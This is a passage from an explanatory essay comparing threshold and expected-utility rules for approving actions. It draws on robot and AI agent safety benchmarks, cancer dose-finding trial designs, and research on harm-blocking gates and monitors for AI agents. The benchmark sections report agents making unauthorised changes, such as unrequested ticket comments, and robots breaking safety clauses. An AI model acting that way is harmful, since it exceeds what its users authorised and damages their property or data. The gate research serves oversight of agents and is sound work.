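Every robot succeeds less than half the time, so a floor of 0.8 would reject them all. This example instead uses 0.4 for both the floor and the ceiling.

| Model | *s* | *h* | *sh* | *q* | Threshold rule | EU, measured *q* | EU if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.101 | 0.06 | approves | +0.225 | +0.266 |
| RDT | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.144 | 0.10 | approves | −0.04 | +0.004 |
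| DP | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.143 | 0.10 | rejects | −0.19 | −0.147 |
| ACT | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.157 | 0.12 | rejects | −0.295 | −0.258 |

The rules agree on three models but disagree on RDT, which the threshold rule misapproves. If success and harm were independent, RDT's rates would make the robot just break even, and approving it would be acceptable. The measured overlap is lower, so more of the damage comes on top of a failure, and the household loses 0.04 in expected utility. This one verdict doesn't show much, because the loss is small and RDT is exactly at the floor, with rates rounded to two decimals.

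Lyu and colleagues also point out that the weaker models in the table did more harm, both when they succeeded and when they failed. ACT did harm in 37.5% of its successes and 54% of its failures, and OpenVLA-oft in 12.5% and 29%.

### Scenes built to cause harm

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to elicit harm by adding a hazard to ordinary tabletop tasks. They put the hazard where the robot was likely to move or grasp, and checked that the task was still possible. If the robot avoided the hazard, their program moved it closer to the robot's path and tried again, up to ten times. Average rates of the intended violation ranged from 65% to 95.5% of runs across the six models tested. The robot both completed the task and triggered the violation in 47% of all runs with OpenVLA-OFT, 48% with VLA-Adapter-Pro and 64% with π0.5.

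The 64% overlap mostly follows from the test's design, so it isn't strong evidence that harm goes with success. Averaged over the groups of scenes, π0.5 triggered the violation 95.5% of the time and completed the task 62.1% of the time. At those rates, *q* must be at least 0.955 + 0.621 − 1, or 57.6% (the lower Fréchet bound).

The model that completed more tasks in ordinary scenes also did more harm in the rigged ones, which is the reverse of what Lyu's team found. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of tasks in ordinary scenes and triggered the violation 65% of the time in rigged scenes. Its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of tasks and triggered the violation 90.5% of the time.

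### Finishing, floundering and doing nothing

The two robot results are consistent because the hazards were in different places. Zhang and colleagues put the hazard on the route to the goal, so a robot that follows the route well is more likely to hit it. OpenVLA did especially badly at the tasks where harm required two events in the right order, and it rarely got far enough to cause harm. In the other robot tests, the hazards were mostly beside the route, and a competent robot avoided them.

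Some harm is a side effect of completing the task. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every model broke a safety clause. Fan and colleagues found 26 tasks, out of 58 with enough successes to judge, on which even the safest model had some unsafe successes. They don't claim that the violations were unavoidable. Still, if every known way of doing a job involves banging the drawer, a more reliable robot will bang it more often. The unrequested comment on the ticket is a similar case in software, where the agent does the job and then does something extra.

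Agents also cause harm when they fail at the task. On one group of tabletop tasks, in which the robot puts groceries in a basket, OpenVLA-7B failed in 30.5% of its runs and broke a clause in 14.5%. All of the unsafe runs were failures. The arm mostly hit itself, which doesn't help with the task. Failed robot runs tend to go on until time runs out, which probably gives the robot more chances to break something. Among the office agents, Kimi K2.5 both missed the goal and made an unauthorised change in 7% of its runs. An agent can do both by editing the wrong calendar entry, for example.

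Agents can also fail safely by doing very little. The phone agents in BeSafe-Bench completed at most about a quarter of their tasks. BeSafe-Bench suggests that they often never reached the point where the risk arose, which inflates their safety rates. This may be why one of them caused harm more often when it succeeded than when it failed. Robots rarely failed by doing so little. Fan's team checked for failures in which the robot never touched anything and found none for most models, so a robot that failed its task had nearly always been moving things around.

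The mix of these three patterns depends on what counts as harm. In the kitchen tests, raising the permitted contact force from 200 to 500 newtons cuts the share of unsafe runs from 51% to 23%. It also changes whether failures or successes are more often unsafe. At 200 newtons, 57% of failures and 46% of successes are unsafe, compared with 21% of failures and 25% of successes at 500. The likely reason is that hard knocks happen in all kinds of failed attempts and the higher limit permits most of them, so more of the remaining harm comes from tilting, which can happen only after the robot has picked up an object.

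### From benchmark rates to a single action

A gate judges one proposed action, but these figures are averages over many tasks. The office agents met the goal in 86% of runs on the unambiguous tasks, but a particular calendar change might have a 99% or a 40% chance of success. Each run also contains several actions, up to 16 steps in SABench, and a harmful run doesn't show what the chances were at the step where the agent went wrong. The counts for single cells can also be small, which makes rare outcomes hard to estimate.

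Pooling easy and hard tasks can make success and harm look dependent even if they are independent within each kind. Suppose they are, and an agent has *s* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.05 on easy tasks and *s* = 0.45 and *h* = 0.45 on hard ones. In an even mixture, *s* is 0.70 and *h* is 0.25, so *sh* is 0.175. The true overlap is the average of 0.0475 and 0.2025, which is 0.125. Harm seems to go with failure only because hard tasks have more of both. Every total above mixes tasks of different difficulty, so pooling probably explains some of the shortfall in *q*. To find out how much, researchers would have to run the same agent many times on each task and count the outcomes task by task. SABench ran each model only once per task, so its results can't show this.

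Pooling can hide dependence too. In SABench, including the ambiguous tasks halves the correlation, from about −0.39 to −0.20.

The benchmarks also define harm differently. SABench counts a stray comment and a confidential email to the wrong person as one unauthorised change each. If only changes visible to outsiders count, its overall rate of harm falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people checked a sample of 106 changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. This supports the program's verdicts in clear cases, but over a quarter of the sample remains unsettled. In BeSafe-Bench, GPT-5 rewrote the tasks, helped judge the runs and was one of the agents under test. The four outcomes for the model OpenVLA add up to 130% in the printed table, so the table has at least one error. All the robot figures except those from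 the 40 real attempts come from simulated physics, which Fan's team warns may get contact forces wrong.

Even so, the results are useful to a team that has estimates of *s* and *h* for an action but not of *q*. Across the individual agents in these tests, leaving out the rigged scenes, the correlation between success and harm runs from about −0.6, for the robot model π0-FAST on the tabletop tasks, to about +0.1, for GPT-4-1106-Preview on phones. For the payment and the database move (*s* = 0.8, *h* = 0.2), that range puts *q* between 0.064 and 0.176, instead of anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The database move is then worth between +0.09 and +0.59, so it is worth making in every case. The payment is worth anything from +0.34 to −0.10, so the team would have to find out whether its bank checks the payee's name.

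## What have drug trials learned from using both rules?

Statisticians who design early cancer trials have worked with the same four outcomes for about thirty years. Success is efficacy, such as a tumour that shrinks, and harm is toxicity, a serious side effect. Many current designs use both rules, first applying two thresholds to determine which doses patients may receive, then choosing one of those doses with a score that weighs efficacy against toxicity.

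For drugs that kill cells, researchers traditionally looked for the highest dose that patients could tolerate, since both efficacy and toxicity rise steeply with the dose. This isn't always true of drugs aimed at a specific target. In *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason researchers now need to measure efficacy alongside toxicity when choosing a dose in trials.

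### Enough confidence about two rates

In 1995 John Bryant and Roger Day added toxicity to the usual two-stage trial of a single treatment. In their design, researchers treat a first group of patients and stop if too few respond or too many have toxicity. Otherwise they treat a second group, and they recommend the treatment only if the response and toxicity counts are both acceptable. Mark Conaway and Gina Petroni also published a design with two tests that year. Their 1996 design allows more toxicity from a treatment with a higher response rate, instead of applying the same two limits to every treatment.

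Trials that compare several doses generally use an admissibility rule. A dose stays in the trial if

P(efficacy rate > floor, given the data) > *p*_E and P(toxicity rate < ceiling, given the data) > *p*_T.

The toxicity rate corresponds to *h*, but *p*_T applies to the researchers' confidence about that rate, as in the trials of drug pairs described earlier. In Matchpoint, a leukaemia trial of the drug ponatinib, the efficacy floor was 45% and the toxicity ceiling was 40%. But *p*_E was only 3% and *p*_T 5%, so a dose stayed in the trial until the researchers were nearly certain that it was too weak or too toxic.

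Two doses with the same *h* can get different verdicts from such a rule. Suppose that 2 of 3 patients had toxicity on one dose and 29 of 48 on another, and that every toxicity rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The next patient's chance of toxicity is then 60% on either dose, so a 40% ceiling on that chance would exclude both. But the first dose passes Matchpoint's toxicity test, because its true rate has an 18% chance of being below 40%. For the second dose that chance is about 0.2%, so it fails.

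Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, show how losses can determine a cut-off on confidence. If wrongly rejecting a hypothesis is *K* times as bad as wrongly keeping it, one should keep it when its probability exceeds 1/(1 + *K*). This is Elkan's formula again, with a gain of 1 and a loss of *K*. A cut-off of 5% would mean that dropping a tolerable dose is 19 times as bad as keeping an intolerable one. That may be reasonable early in a trial, when keeping a dose exposes a few more patients to it and dropping it may lose a useful treatment.

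The Matchpoint team instead chose its cut-offs by checking what the design would do in hypothetical cases. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* reports that both cut-offs were 5% at first. The trial started at the third of four doses, and the team asked what would happen if all three patients in the first group had toxicity and no efficacy. The lowest dose then had the best score, but a separate rule against skipping untried doses meant that the second dose had to be tried first. The second dose was inadmissible because it had only a 3.7% chance of adequate efficacy. The third had a 5.1% chance of tolerable toxicity, so close to the cut-off that a small numerical error could exclude it too. In a substantial share of runs on the same data, the software recommended stopping the trial.

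The team didn't want to stop after three patients, because three toxicities out of three are still compatible with a true rate of about 29%. It lowered *p*_E to 3%, which allowed the second dose again. Each rule had seemed sensible alone, and the team noticed the problem only when it applied all of them to a concrete case.

### Scoring a dose by its two rates

Among the admissible doses, the design still has to choose. EffTox, which Peter Thall and John Cook published in 2004, does this with contours, lines on a graph that join pairs of efficacy and toxicity rates with the same score. In the version that Matchpoint used, the score is

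1 − {[(1 − s)/(1 − a)]^p + (h/b)^p}^(1/p).

Here *s* and *h* are a dose's estimated efficacy and toxicity rates, *a* is the lowest acceptable efficacy if toxicity is impossible, and *b* is the highest acceptable toxicity if efficacy is certain. The exponent *p* sets how sharply the contours bend. Matchpoint used *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.7 and *p* = 2.07. A dose with 50% efficacy and 10% toxicity then scores 0.16, and one with 60% efficacy and 30% toxicity scores 0.22, so the design ranks the second dose higher.

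EffTox models the association between efficacy and toxicity, but its score contains only the two rates. How often both occur in the same patient can influence the choice of dose only by changing the estimates of those rates. For example, if one patient in a group of three has efficacy, another has toxicity and the third has neither, EffTox may recommend a different dose than it would if one patient had both and two had neither.

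If the contours are too flat, a little extra toxicity outweighs a large gain in efficacy, so the design may keep recommending a low dose and never collect the data that would show a higher one to be better. The illustrative example in the original EffTox paper had this fault. Thall later advised researchers to choose points that produce a reasonably steep contour, rather than ask clinicians which points they consider equally good.

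That advice can improve a trial, but once researchers adjust the contours to make a design explore, the contours no longer represent anyone's preferences. The dose with the highest score may therefore not be the one the clinicians would choose if they knew the true rates.

### Four values for a patient's outcome

A later group of designs scores what happens to each patient instead of scoring the rates. Thall and Hoang Nguyen published an early one in 2012, for outcomes graded in several levels. BOIN12, from Ruitao Lin's group in 2020, uses the four-outcome version in a simpler type of trial, with the 100-to-0 scale described earlier. Hall and colleagues cite a textbook by Yuan, Nguyen and Thall for middle values that are likely to suit many settings:

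| | Toxicity | No toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 50 | 100 |
| No efficacy | 0 | 30 |

The mean utility of a dose is then 30 + 70*s* − 30*h* − 20*q*. The last term appears because toxicity lowers the utility by 50 for a patient who responds and by only 30 for one who doesn't, so *k* is −20.

With these values, the choice between the two doses just compared depends on how often efficacy and toxicity occur in the same patient. If the two are independent, the weaker dose is worth 61 and the stronger one 59.4, the reverse of their order on Matchpoint's contours. But if none of the patients who respond to the stronger dose have toxicity, that dose is worth 63, more than the weaker dose's maximum of 62.

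Clinicians can check a middle value by comparing its outcome with a gamble, as the office team could for the clean-up. If they clearly prefer efficacy with toxicity to a 50-50 gamble between the best outcome and the worst, that outcome's value should be above 50. They also need to check the two middle values together, because these determine *k*. If the two values add up to 100, as 60 and 40 do, *k* is zero.

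These numbers rank the doses but don't show whether any of them is worth giving. Suppose the standard treatment has a 50% response rate and no toxicity. Its mean utility is 65, higher than that of either new dose. A design that picks the new dose with the highest mean utility would still recommend one, unless another rule can stop the trial.

*BAR12* (Yang, Thall and colleagues, 2026) is a trial design for cell therapies whose manufacturing process changes during the trial. It first applies admissibility rules, which exclude doses that fail a toxicity test or an efficacy test, and then chooses the dose with the highest mean utility among the rest. If no dose remains, the trial ends without a recommendation. An excluded dose can return only after the manufacturing process changes, since the new cells may be safer or more effective. The model also estimates how similar the new process is to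 the old one, and gives the earlier patients' data more weight when the two are more similar.

### A trial that got stuck

Hall and colleagues began their work while designing a trial of four doses in patients whose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had returned or resisted treatment. Efficacy meant a partial response within two four-week cycles, and toxicity meant a side effect serious enough to limit the dose. The clinicians set a minimum of 50% for efficacy and a maximum of 40% for toxicity.

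The team first considered EffTox and drew a contour through three points that the clinicians had supplied. The contour treated 60% efficacy with 40% toxicity as equal to 100% efficacy with 50% toxicity, so 40 more points of efficacy made up for only 10 more points of toxicity. In simulations, the design tended to stay at low doses even when the two highest doses were the best. The contour also did not match the clinicians' preferences. When the team showed them pairs of points on the same contour within the admissible region, they strongly preferred the ones with more efficacy.

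The four-outcome values produced steeper contours, which the clinicians also objected to. With 50 and 30 as the middle values and efficacy independent of toxicity, a dose with 60% efficacy and 30% toxicity has about the same mean utility as one with 82% efficacy and 60% toxicity. Where a contour extended to unacceptable toxicity, the clinicians strongly preferred its less toxic points.

Hall and colleagues conclude that admissibility rules compensate for scores that are too simple. On this view, a good enough utility function would already give a low value to a dose with 60% toxicity, so the design wouldn't need a separate rule to exclude it. They also point out that stricter rules can leave a design stuck at low doses, while lenient ones do little to exclude bad doses early in a trial, when there are few patients.

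Their alternative assigns utility to the rates themselves. Each rate has a reference point, which was 50% for efficacy and 35% for toxicity in their simulations. Shortfalls count twice as much as equal improvements, so a fall in efficacy from 50% to 40% subtracts twice as much utility as a rise to 60% adds. The function also lets clinicians express a dislike of uncertainty about the rates. To measure that dislike, one can ask what guaranteed efficacy rate they would accept in place of a 50-50 gamble between a treatment with 40% efficacy and one with 60%. Someone who dislikes the gamble will name a rate below 50%.

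They simulated 2,000 trials in each of ten scenarios, with up to 45 patients per trial. The comparison design used four-outcome values of 25 for both efficacy and toxicity and 15 for neither, and both designs applied the same admissibility rules. In eight scenarios there was a best dose to find:

| Efficacy and toxicity of the best dose | New design chose it | Four-outcome design chose it |
|---|---|---|
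| 85%, 15% | 86.2% | 90.4% |
| 55%, 15% | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| 75%, 23% | 54.9% | 29.2% |
| 51%, 23% | 28.0% | 21.3% |
| 55%, 35% | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| 60%, 26% | 31.0% | 39.1% |
| 70%, 23% | 46.9% | 27.9% |
| 60%, 35% | 61.4% | 50.8% |

The new design did better in five of the eight scenarios that had an acceptable dose and worse in three. In the two scenarios with no acceptable dose, the designs stopped about equally often. Hall and colleagues present this as a proof of concept.

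The largest gap in the table is weaker evidence about finding good doses than it seems. In that scenario, the four-outcome design usually chose the next dose up, which had 85% efficacy and 35% toxicity. By the design's own values, that dose is worth 64 and the "best" one 65, so the two are nearly equal. With the more usual middle values of 50 and 30, the higher dose is slightly better. The new design chose the lower dose more often mainly because its utility function penalises the extra toxicity more heavily. That is an improvement only if the function describes what clinicians want, and Hall and colleagues say they are still working on this.

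Other simulations support the claim that the thresholds were compensating for a fault in the utility score. In the preprint of the paper, Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2025) replaced the two thresholds in the four-outcome design with a single minimum on utility. In a scenario where the strongest dose had 90% efficacy and 51% toxicity, the design then chose that dose in 54.6% of trials, up from 34.2%. The utility function rated the extra efficacy as worth the toxicity, and only the toxicity threshold had kept the design from choosing that dose more often.

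But the new utility function still needed a cut-off. Hall and colleagues considered a separate utility for stopping the trial too hard to specify, so they set a minimum utility and stop the trial when every dose very probably falls below it. In the last scenario in the table, their most lenient minimum led 27.6% of trials to end without a dose, compared with 4.1% under the two separate thresholds, and reduced correct choices from 59.4% to 43.8%. (The paper's tables give slightly different baseline figures for the same design.) The benefit was that more trials ended without a dose when every dose was too toxic. The minimum serves as the value of not acting, which the clinicians have to supply either way.

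### Assuming the overlap away

A design can assign values to four outcomes and still ignore how often success and harm occur together. Hall and colleagues show this in an appendix to the preprint. If efficacy and toxicity are independent, *q* equals *sh*, and the mean utility becomes

u(both) · s + u(neither) · (1 − h) + [1 − u(neither) − u(both)] · s(1 − h),

on a scale where the best outcome is 1 and the worst 0. Only the two rates remain.

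Their own 2026 simulations work this way, using separate models for efficacy and toxicity and drawing the two outcomes separately for each simulated patient. At 60% efficacy and 35% toxicity, the comparison design calculates a mean utility of 48. With the same values and rates, the true mean could be anywhere from 40, if every toxicity occurs in a patient who responds, to 61, if none does. The next dose up, with 70% efficacy and 50% toxicity, has a mean utility of 46 if the two outcomes are independent. The calculated utilities of the two doses therefore differ by 2 points, while the first dose's true value could vary by as much as 21 depending on how often efficacy and toxicity occur in the same patient.

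A better probability model would fix this for the four-outcome design but not for the new one, because the new design's utility function takes only the two rates as inputs. BAR12 avoids the problem by assuming each patient has a hidden characteristic that affects both outcomes, and averaging the utilities over the resulting joint probabilities.

### Fifty helped and fifty harmed

The best-known argument for counting joint outcomes in trials comes from advocates of *desirability of outcome ranking* (DOOR), which ranks patients from best to worst by everything that happened to them, instead of analysing efficacy and safety separately. In *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 treated patients, of whom 50 benefit and 50 suffer an equally important harm. If these are the same 50 patients, the harm cancels each patient's benefit,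 and Hamasaki and colleagues call the treatment worthless. If they are different patients, 50 people benefit without being harmed, and Hamasaki and colleagues call the treatment good "if one can find the right patients".

They are right that separate counts of benefits and harms can't distinguish these cases, but it doesn't follow that one case is better. Suppose a patient with only the benefit scores +1, one with only the harm scores −1, and one with both or neither scores 0. If the same patients have both, all 100 score 0. If different patients have them, 50 score +1 and 50 score −1, so the average is still 0. This is the case of *k* = 0 again.

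The two cases can have different averages if the values aren't additive. With the usual scores of 50 for both benefit and toxicity and 30 for neither, the average is 40 if the same patients have both and 50 if the patients are different. But if those scores are 80 and 40, because toxicity is much worse for someone who gets no benefit, the average when the same patients have both rises to 60, which is higher than when the patients are different. The example alone doesn't show which case is better.

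Selection is the other way to separate them, and the condition about finding the right patients depends on it. Suppose a test identifies 80% of the patients who would benefit and wrongly picks out 20% of those who would be harmed. Treating only the patients it selects helps 40 people and harms 10, for a total of +30. When the same patients have both the benefit and the harm, no test can help, because every patient ends at 0 with or without treatment. In the second case, the treatment therefore has an advantage only once somebody has the test.

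DOOR's main statistic can't distinguish the two cases either. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient from one group did better than one from the other, with ties counted as half. In the group where different patients had the benefit and the harm, a patient with only the benefit beats everyone in the group where the same patients had both, and a patient with only the harm loses to everyone there. The probability is therefore exactly 50%, however the two middle outcomes are ranked. Hamasaki and colleagues warn that 50% doesn't mean the outcomes are distributed alike, and they recommend a second analysis that grades each outcome from 0 to 100 and compares the averages. This second analysis compares expected utilities, and it can distinguish the groups whenever *k* isn't zero.

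One of their real examples shows that a joint count reveals how bad events are spread across patients, which separate totals do not. In a trial for complicated urinary tract infections, 374 patients received doripenem and 374 received levofloxacin. Treatment failed in 81 patients on doripenem and 113 on levofloxacin, but doripenem patients had more infectious complications (23 against 5) and more serious adverse events (25 against 14). The totals were almost equal, at 129 and 132, but the events were spread differently. On doripenem, 70.3% of patients had no bad event, compared with 67.6% on levofloxacin, while 17 doripenem patients and 10 levofloxacin patients survived with two or more.

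If each bad event subtracts the same amount, doripenem and levofloxacin nearly tie. If a second event subtracts only half as much as the first, doripenem comes out slightly ahead, and if it subtracts twice as much, levofloxacin does. These comparisons leave out one death, on doripenem. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but analyzing efficacy and safety separately would not have shown that the comparison depends on how bad a second event is.

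### From patients to single actions

The Matchpoint team's method of testing its design is easy to apply to agents. Each patient has one of four outcomes, so a group of three has 20 possible results if order doesn't matter. The team calculated the recommended dose for each result in advance. A team that runs an agent can likewise invent a few dozen actions with different values of *s*, *h* and *q*, and review the decision its rule gives for each.

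The clinicians' objections suggest a second check. If an agent's utilities give EU = *s* − 9*h*, an action with (*s*, *h*) = (0.80, 0.05) and one with (0.98, 0.07) both have an expected utility of 0.35. The team should look at such pairs and ask whether it is indifferent between them. A strong preference for one means the utilities are wrong or the team cares about something the formula leaves out.

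The low confidence cut-offs used in drug trials do not suit the approval of an agent's actions. Researchers can justify giving a dose with an estimated 60% chance of toxicity because the result will help them choose doses for later patients. Deleting the wrong archive may teach an agent's owners something, but approving one deletion rarely yields enough information to justify a probable loss. A gate that blocked an action only when there was at least a 95% probability that its chance of harm exceeded the ceiling would approve many actions whose estimated chance of harm was well above that ceiling.

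Attitudes to uncertainty about the rates also matter less for a single action. Under the four-outcome values, a treatment with 75% efficacy is as good as a 50-50 gamble between one with 50% and one with 100%, if toxicity is the same. Hall and colleagues see this as a limitation. It may be one for a drug that thousands of people will take, because the gamble could leave all of them with the weaker treatment. But a single patient has a 75% chance of responding either way. Similarly, if the team can't learn more first, a 10% chance of harm from one action should count the same whether the estimate comes from thousands of past runs or from a rough guess. If approving the action means approving it for every later run, the team's position is closer to a drug regulator's.

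The statistical models need checking before anyone uses them for agents. In BAR12, a patient's hidden characteristic shifts efficacy and toxicity in the same direction, so for any given dose the model can only treat the two as independent or positively associated. That may suit a cell therapy in which a stronger reaction brings both. But in most of the agent tests described earlier, harm was more common in runs that failed, and this model could not reproduce that pattern.

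## What do gates built for AI agents do, and how well do they decide?

Researchers have built gates for AI agents that use part of one rule or parts of both. Some gates check only the probability of harm and rely on the agent to propose useful actions. Others compare expected losses, as *CASEL* and *CATWAY* do, and one also caps the probability of harm.

### A ceiling on harm alone

A gate that puts a ceiling on *h* needs a good estimate of *h*. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how a gate can keep the true probability of harm under a ceiling when several theories of the world fit the data. Weighting the theories' estimates by plausibility can miss a danger if the other theories outweigh the correct one, so their gate uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still credible.

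The gate ranks theories from most to least probable given the data. It counts a theory as credible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The gate rejects the action if the chance of harm under any credible theory is above the ceiling *C*.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and imply chances of harm of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 respectively. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 0.071. With α at 0.05, the gate keeps all three theories and uses the highest estimate, 0.5. With α at 0.2, it drops the third theory and uses 0.05, the higher of the remaining two. The method is far more cautious than averaging when α is small, but can be less cautious when α is large.

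If α is below δ times the true theory's initial probability, the gate is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, never to underestimate the harm. This condition is demanding, because with 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 0.05, α has to be below about 0.00005.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. A lever's payoff is the number of paying features it has, plus random noise. If the payoff on any turn exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise it lasts up to 25 turns, unless the gate blocks every lever. They played 10,000 games for each gate and compared several ceilings:

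- A gate that knew the hidden list had almost no explosions at low ceilings, but many at a ceiling of 0.1. If every turn carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93%.
- A gate that averaged over the theories had no explosions at low ceilings and frequent ones at higher ceilings. It generally earned less than the gate that knew the list.
- The cautious method with α near 0 blocked almost everything, so it had few explosions and little reward, even at the higher ceilings.
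- With α near 1 it blocked very little and exploded often. The extra risk brought extra reward up to a point, but at a ceiling of 0.1 the explosions came early enough to reduce the reward.

Harm in this game comes from high payoffs, so the best levers are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. An explosion forfeits any further payoffs, up to 24 on the first turn and none on the last. If only the payoffs matter, the ceiling should therefore rise as the game goes on, but *C* is fixed. A harm ceiling also sets no minimum for success, so it approves any action that is safe enough, even one that is certain to achieve nothing.

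In their results, the cautious method usually overestimated the harm over all actions, but when α was large, it usually underestimated the harm for actions with a true 50% chance of harm. The overestimates came mostly from the less dangerous actions, so a gate that tests well overall can still be wrong about the actions that most need blocking.

In 2025 Bengio and a larger group proposed a "Scientist AI", a model that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Among other uses, it could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action does harm. The system would block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. LawZero's 2026 design, which has separate limits for each answer and for the whole deployment, continues that work.

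### A memory gate with three conditions

For the gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, let *R* be the expected loss from proceeding and κ the loss from abstaining. An action that relies on a stored memory may proceed only if

R ≤ κ, R ≤ δ and P(loss > δ) ≤ ε.

The condition *R* ≤ κ is the expected-utility rule with the signs reversed. The other two conditions cap the expected loss and the probability of a large loss, respectively. (Here δ is an amount of loss, not a probability as in the slot-machine guarantee.) No condition sets a separate minimum for success, because a failed task counts as a loss, as do harms such as a message to the wrong recipient.

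If its estimates are right, this gate can't produce a misapproval, because every action it approves has an expected loss no higher than that of abstaining. It can still produce misrejections. Suppose κ is 1, δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.05. An action with a 10% chance of losing 4 has an expected loss of 0.4, compared with a loss of 1 from abstaining. But the gate still abstains, because the action's chance of a large loss is twice the cap.

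The cap on probability also brings back the problem with free information. An action with a 4% chance of losing 4 passes, with an expected loss of 0.16. Suppose a free check would show the chance to be either 0 or 8%, with equal probability. The gate would abstain after the 8% result, at a loss of 1, so the average loss with the check is 0.5. Because the gate calculates the value of a check from its own rule, it would skip this one and proceed.

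Checks are the gate's main purpose. A stored address may be good enough for posting some printed documents but not for shipping something valuable. Say the address has a 20% chance of being wrong, abstaining costs 1, and a check costs 0.1 and is right 90% of the time. Without the two caps, the best policy depends on the loss from using a wrong address:

| Loss from a wrong address | Best decision |
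|---|---|
| below 2 | proceed without checking |
| 2 to 32 | check first |
| above 32 | abstain without checking |

At the highest stakes, the check isn't reliable enough to be worth running. A gate that uses only the probability that the memory is wrong would treat all these shipments alike.

A test that varied only the size of the loss supports the argument. The gate ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It never proceeded harmfully in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss proceeded harmfully in 64.2% of them.

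The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools, with 640 cases repeated three times. Approving everything led to harm in two-thirds of the cases that the gate could judge, and running every available check still led to harm in 23.7%. The full gate led to no harm in these cases and eventually approved every safe proposal. A static version also led to no harm, but the full gate spent a third less on checks. Harm occurred in 7% of all runs when counting mistakes that began with the agent's plan, which the gate wasn't designed to catch.

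A simplified version of the gate did worse on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, where it approved only 70.5% of the safe proposals. Compared with approving everything, it cut the share of runs that did harm from 19.5% to 10%, but task success fell from 35.5% to 28%. If harm is equally bad whether or not the task succeeds, and ignoring the resources the checks use, the gate is worthwhile when one harm is worse than losing about 0.8 of a success.

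These results don't show that the comparison with abstaining helped. The setting chosen in development put the loss from abstaining at 1, and the gate's harm-free settings had δ at 0.5 or lower. With those values, any action that meets the cap on expected loss also beats abstaining, so the decision to proceed depends only on the two caps. None of the main comparisons removes only the cap on probability, so they don't show how much that cap contributes either.

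### The same risk score, opposite decisions

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested how much a gate loses by deciding from a risk score instead of comparing the options. Their gate watches an agent during a task and lets it continue, hands the task to a stronger agent, or quits. A common method estimates the probability that the agent will fail and intervenes when it is high enough. But two runs can have the same score even though a handoff would rescue only one of them, a difficulty that Lin and colleagues also raised. A gate that applies a cut-off to that score cannot hand over the run that would be rescued and quit the other.

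Their criterion concerns *summaries*, the numbers a gate uses to describe a situation. A summary is sufficient if some rule that uses only those numbers always picks a best option. When the only options are to continue or to intervene, the summary only has to show which has the higher expected utility.

If the summary isn't sufficient, the loss is

E[max Q(option)] − E[max E(Q(option) | summary)],

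where *Q* is the expected utility of an option in the actual situation. The first term picks the best option in every situation. The second has to pick one option for all situations that look the same. Suppose the two runs are equally common, and continuing is worth −1 in both. A handoff is worth 0.8 in the first run and −1.2 in the second, and quitting is worth 0. A gate that can tell them apart gets 0.8 and 0, an average of 0.4. One that sees only the failure score does best by always quitting, for an average of 0.

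#### Replaying a run

Ordinary records show only what happened after the option taken. To find out what the other options would have led to, Zhang and colleagues replayed each run to a chosen point, checked that every step matched the original, and tried each option from there. They used the results to train some of the gates and score all of them. In use, a gate decides only from what has happened so far, without trying out the options.

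The study measured *regret*, the utility of the best option at each point minus the utility of the option the gate chose. Its main environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with two small language models as agents and a perfect expert to take the handoffs.

| What the gate used | Regret |
|---|---|
| Failure score with two cut-offs | 0.506 |
| Failure score, best cut-offs and order of actions in hindsight | 0.275 |
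| One score trained on the results of handoffs | 0.229 |
| The full set of features | 0.110 |

Both cut-offs here are on the failure score, and divide it into ranges for continuing, handing over and quitting. They aren't a minimum for success and a maximum for harm. The hindsight row shows that poor cut-offs explain more than half of the gap between 0.506 and 0.110. Each run had only 4 to 20 examples for choosing them. No pair of cut-offs on that score could close the remaining gap of 0.165.

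The gates in this table differ in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test. They changed only what the score was trained to predict, and kept the features, learning method and procedure for choosing cut-offs the same. Regret was 0.513 when the score was trained to predict failure and 0.094 when it was trained to predict the utility of a handoff. The same change cut regret from 0.295 to 0.098 in a second set of runs, mostly at points in the middle of a task.

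Predicting the utility of continuing lowered regret only to 0.451, so replacing a probability with a utility isn't enough if the utility describes only one option. Predicting the difference in utility between handing over and continuing gave a regret of 0.152, worse than the 0.094 from predicting the utility of handing over alone. The difference alone isn't enough to decide when to quit, because both options may be worse than quitting. A gate that estimated both utilities had the lowest regret, 0.069.

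#### Accurate probabilities weren't enough

The failure score was often accurate but unhelpful. When it was above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed throughout the scale.

Zhang and colleagues also recalibrated a confidence score to match the observed frequencies. This cut its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even after they chose new cut-offs. The recalibration left the cases in the same order, so a cut-off could divide them only in the same ways as before. Another recalibration method, which gave some cases equal scores, raised the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462.

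#### The online test

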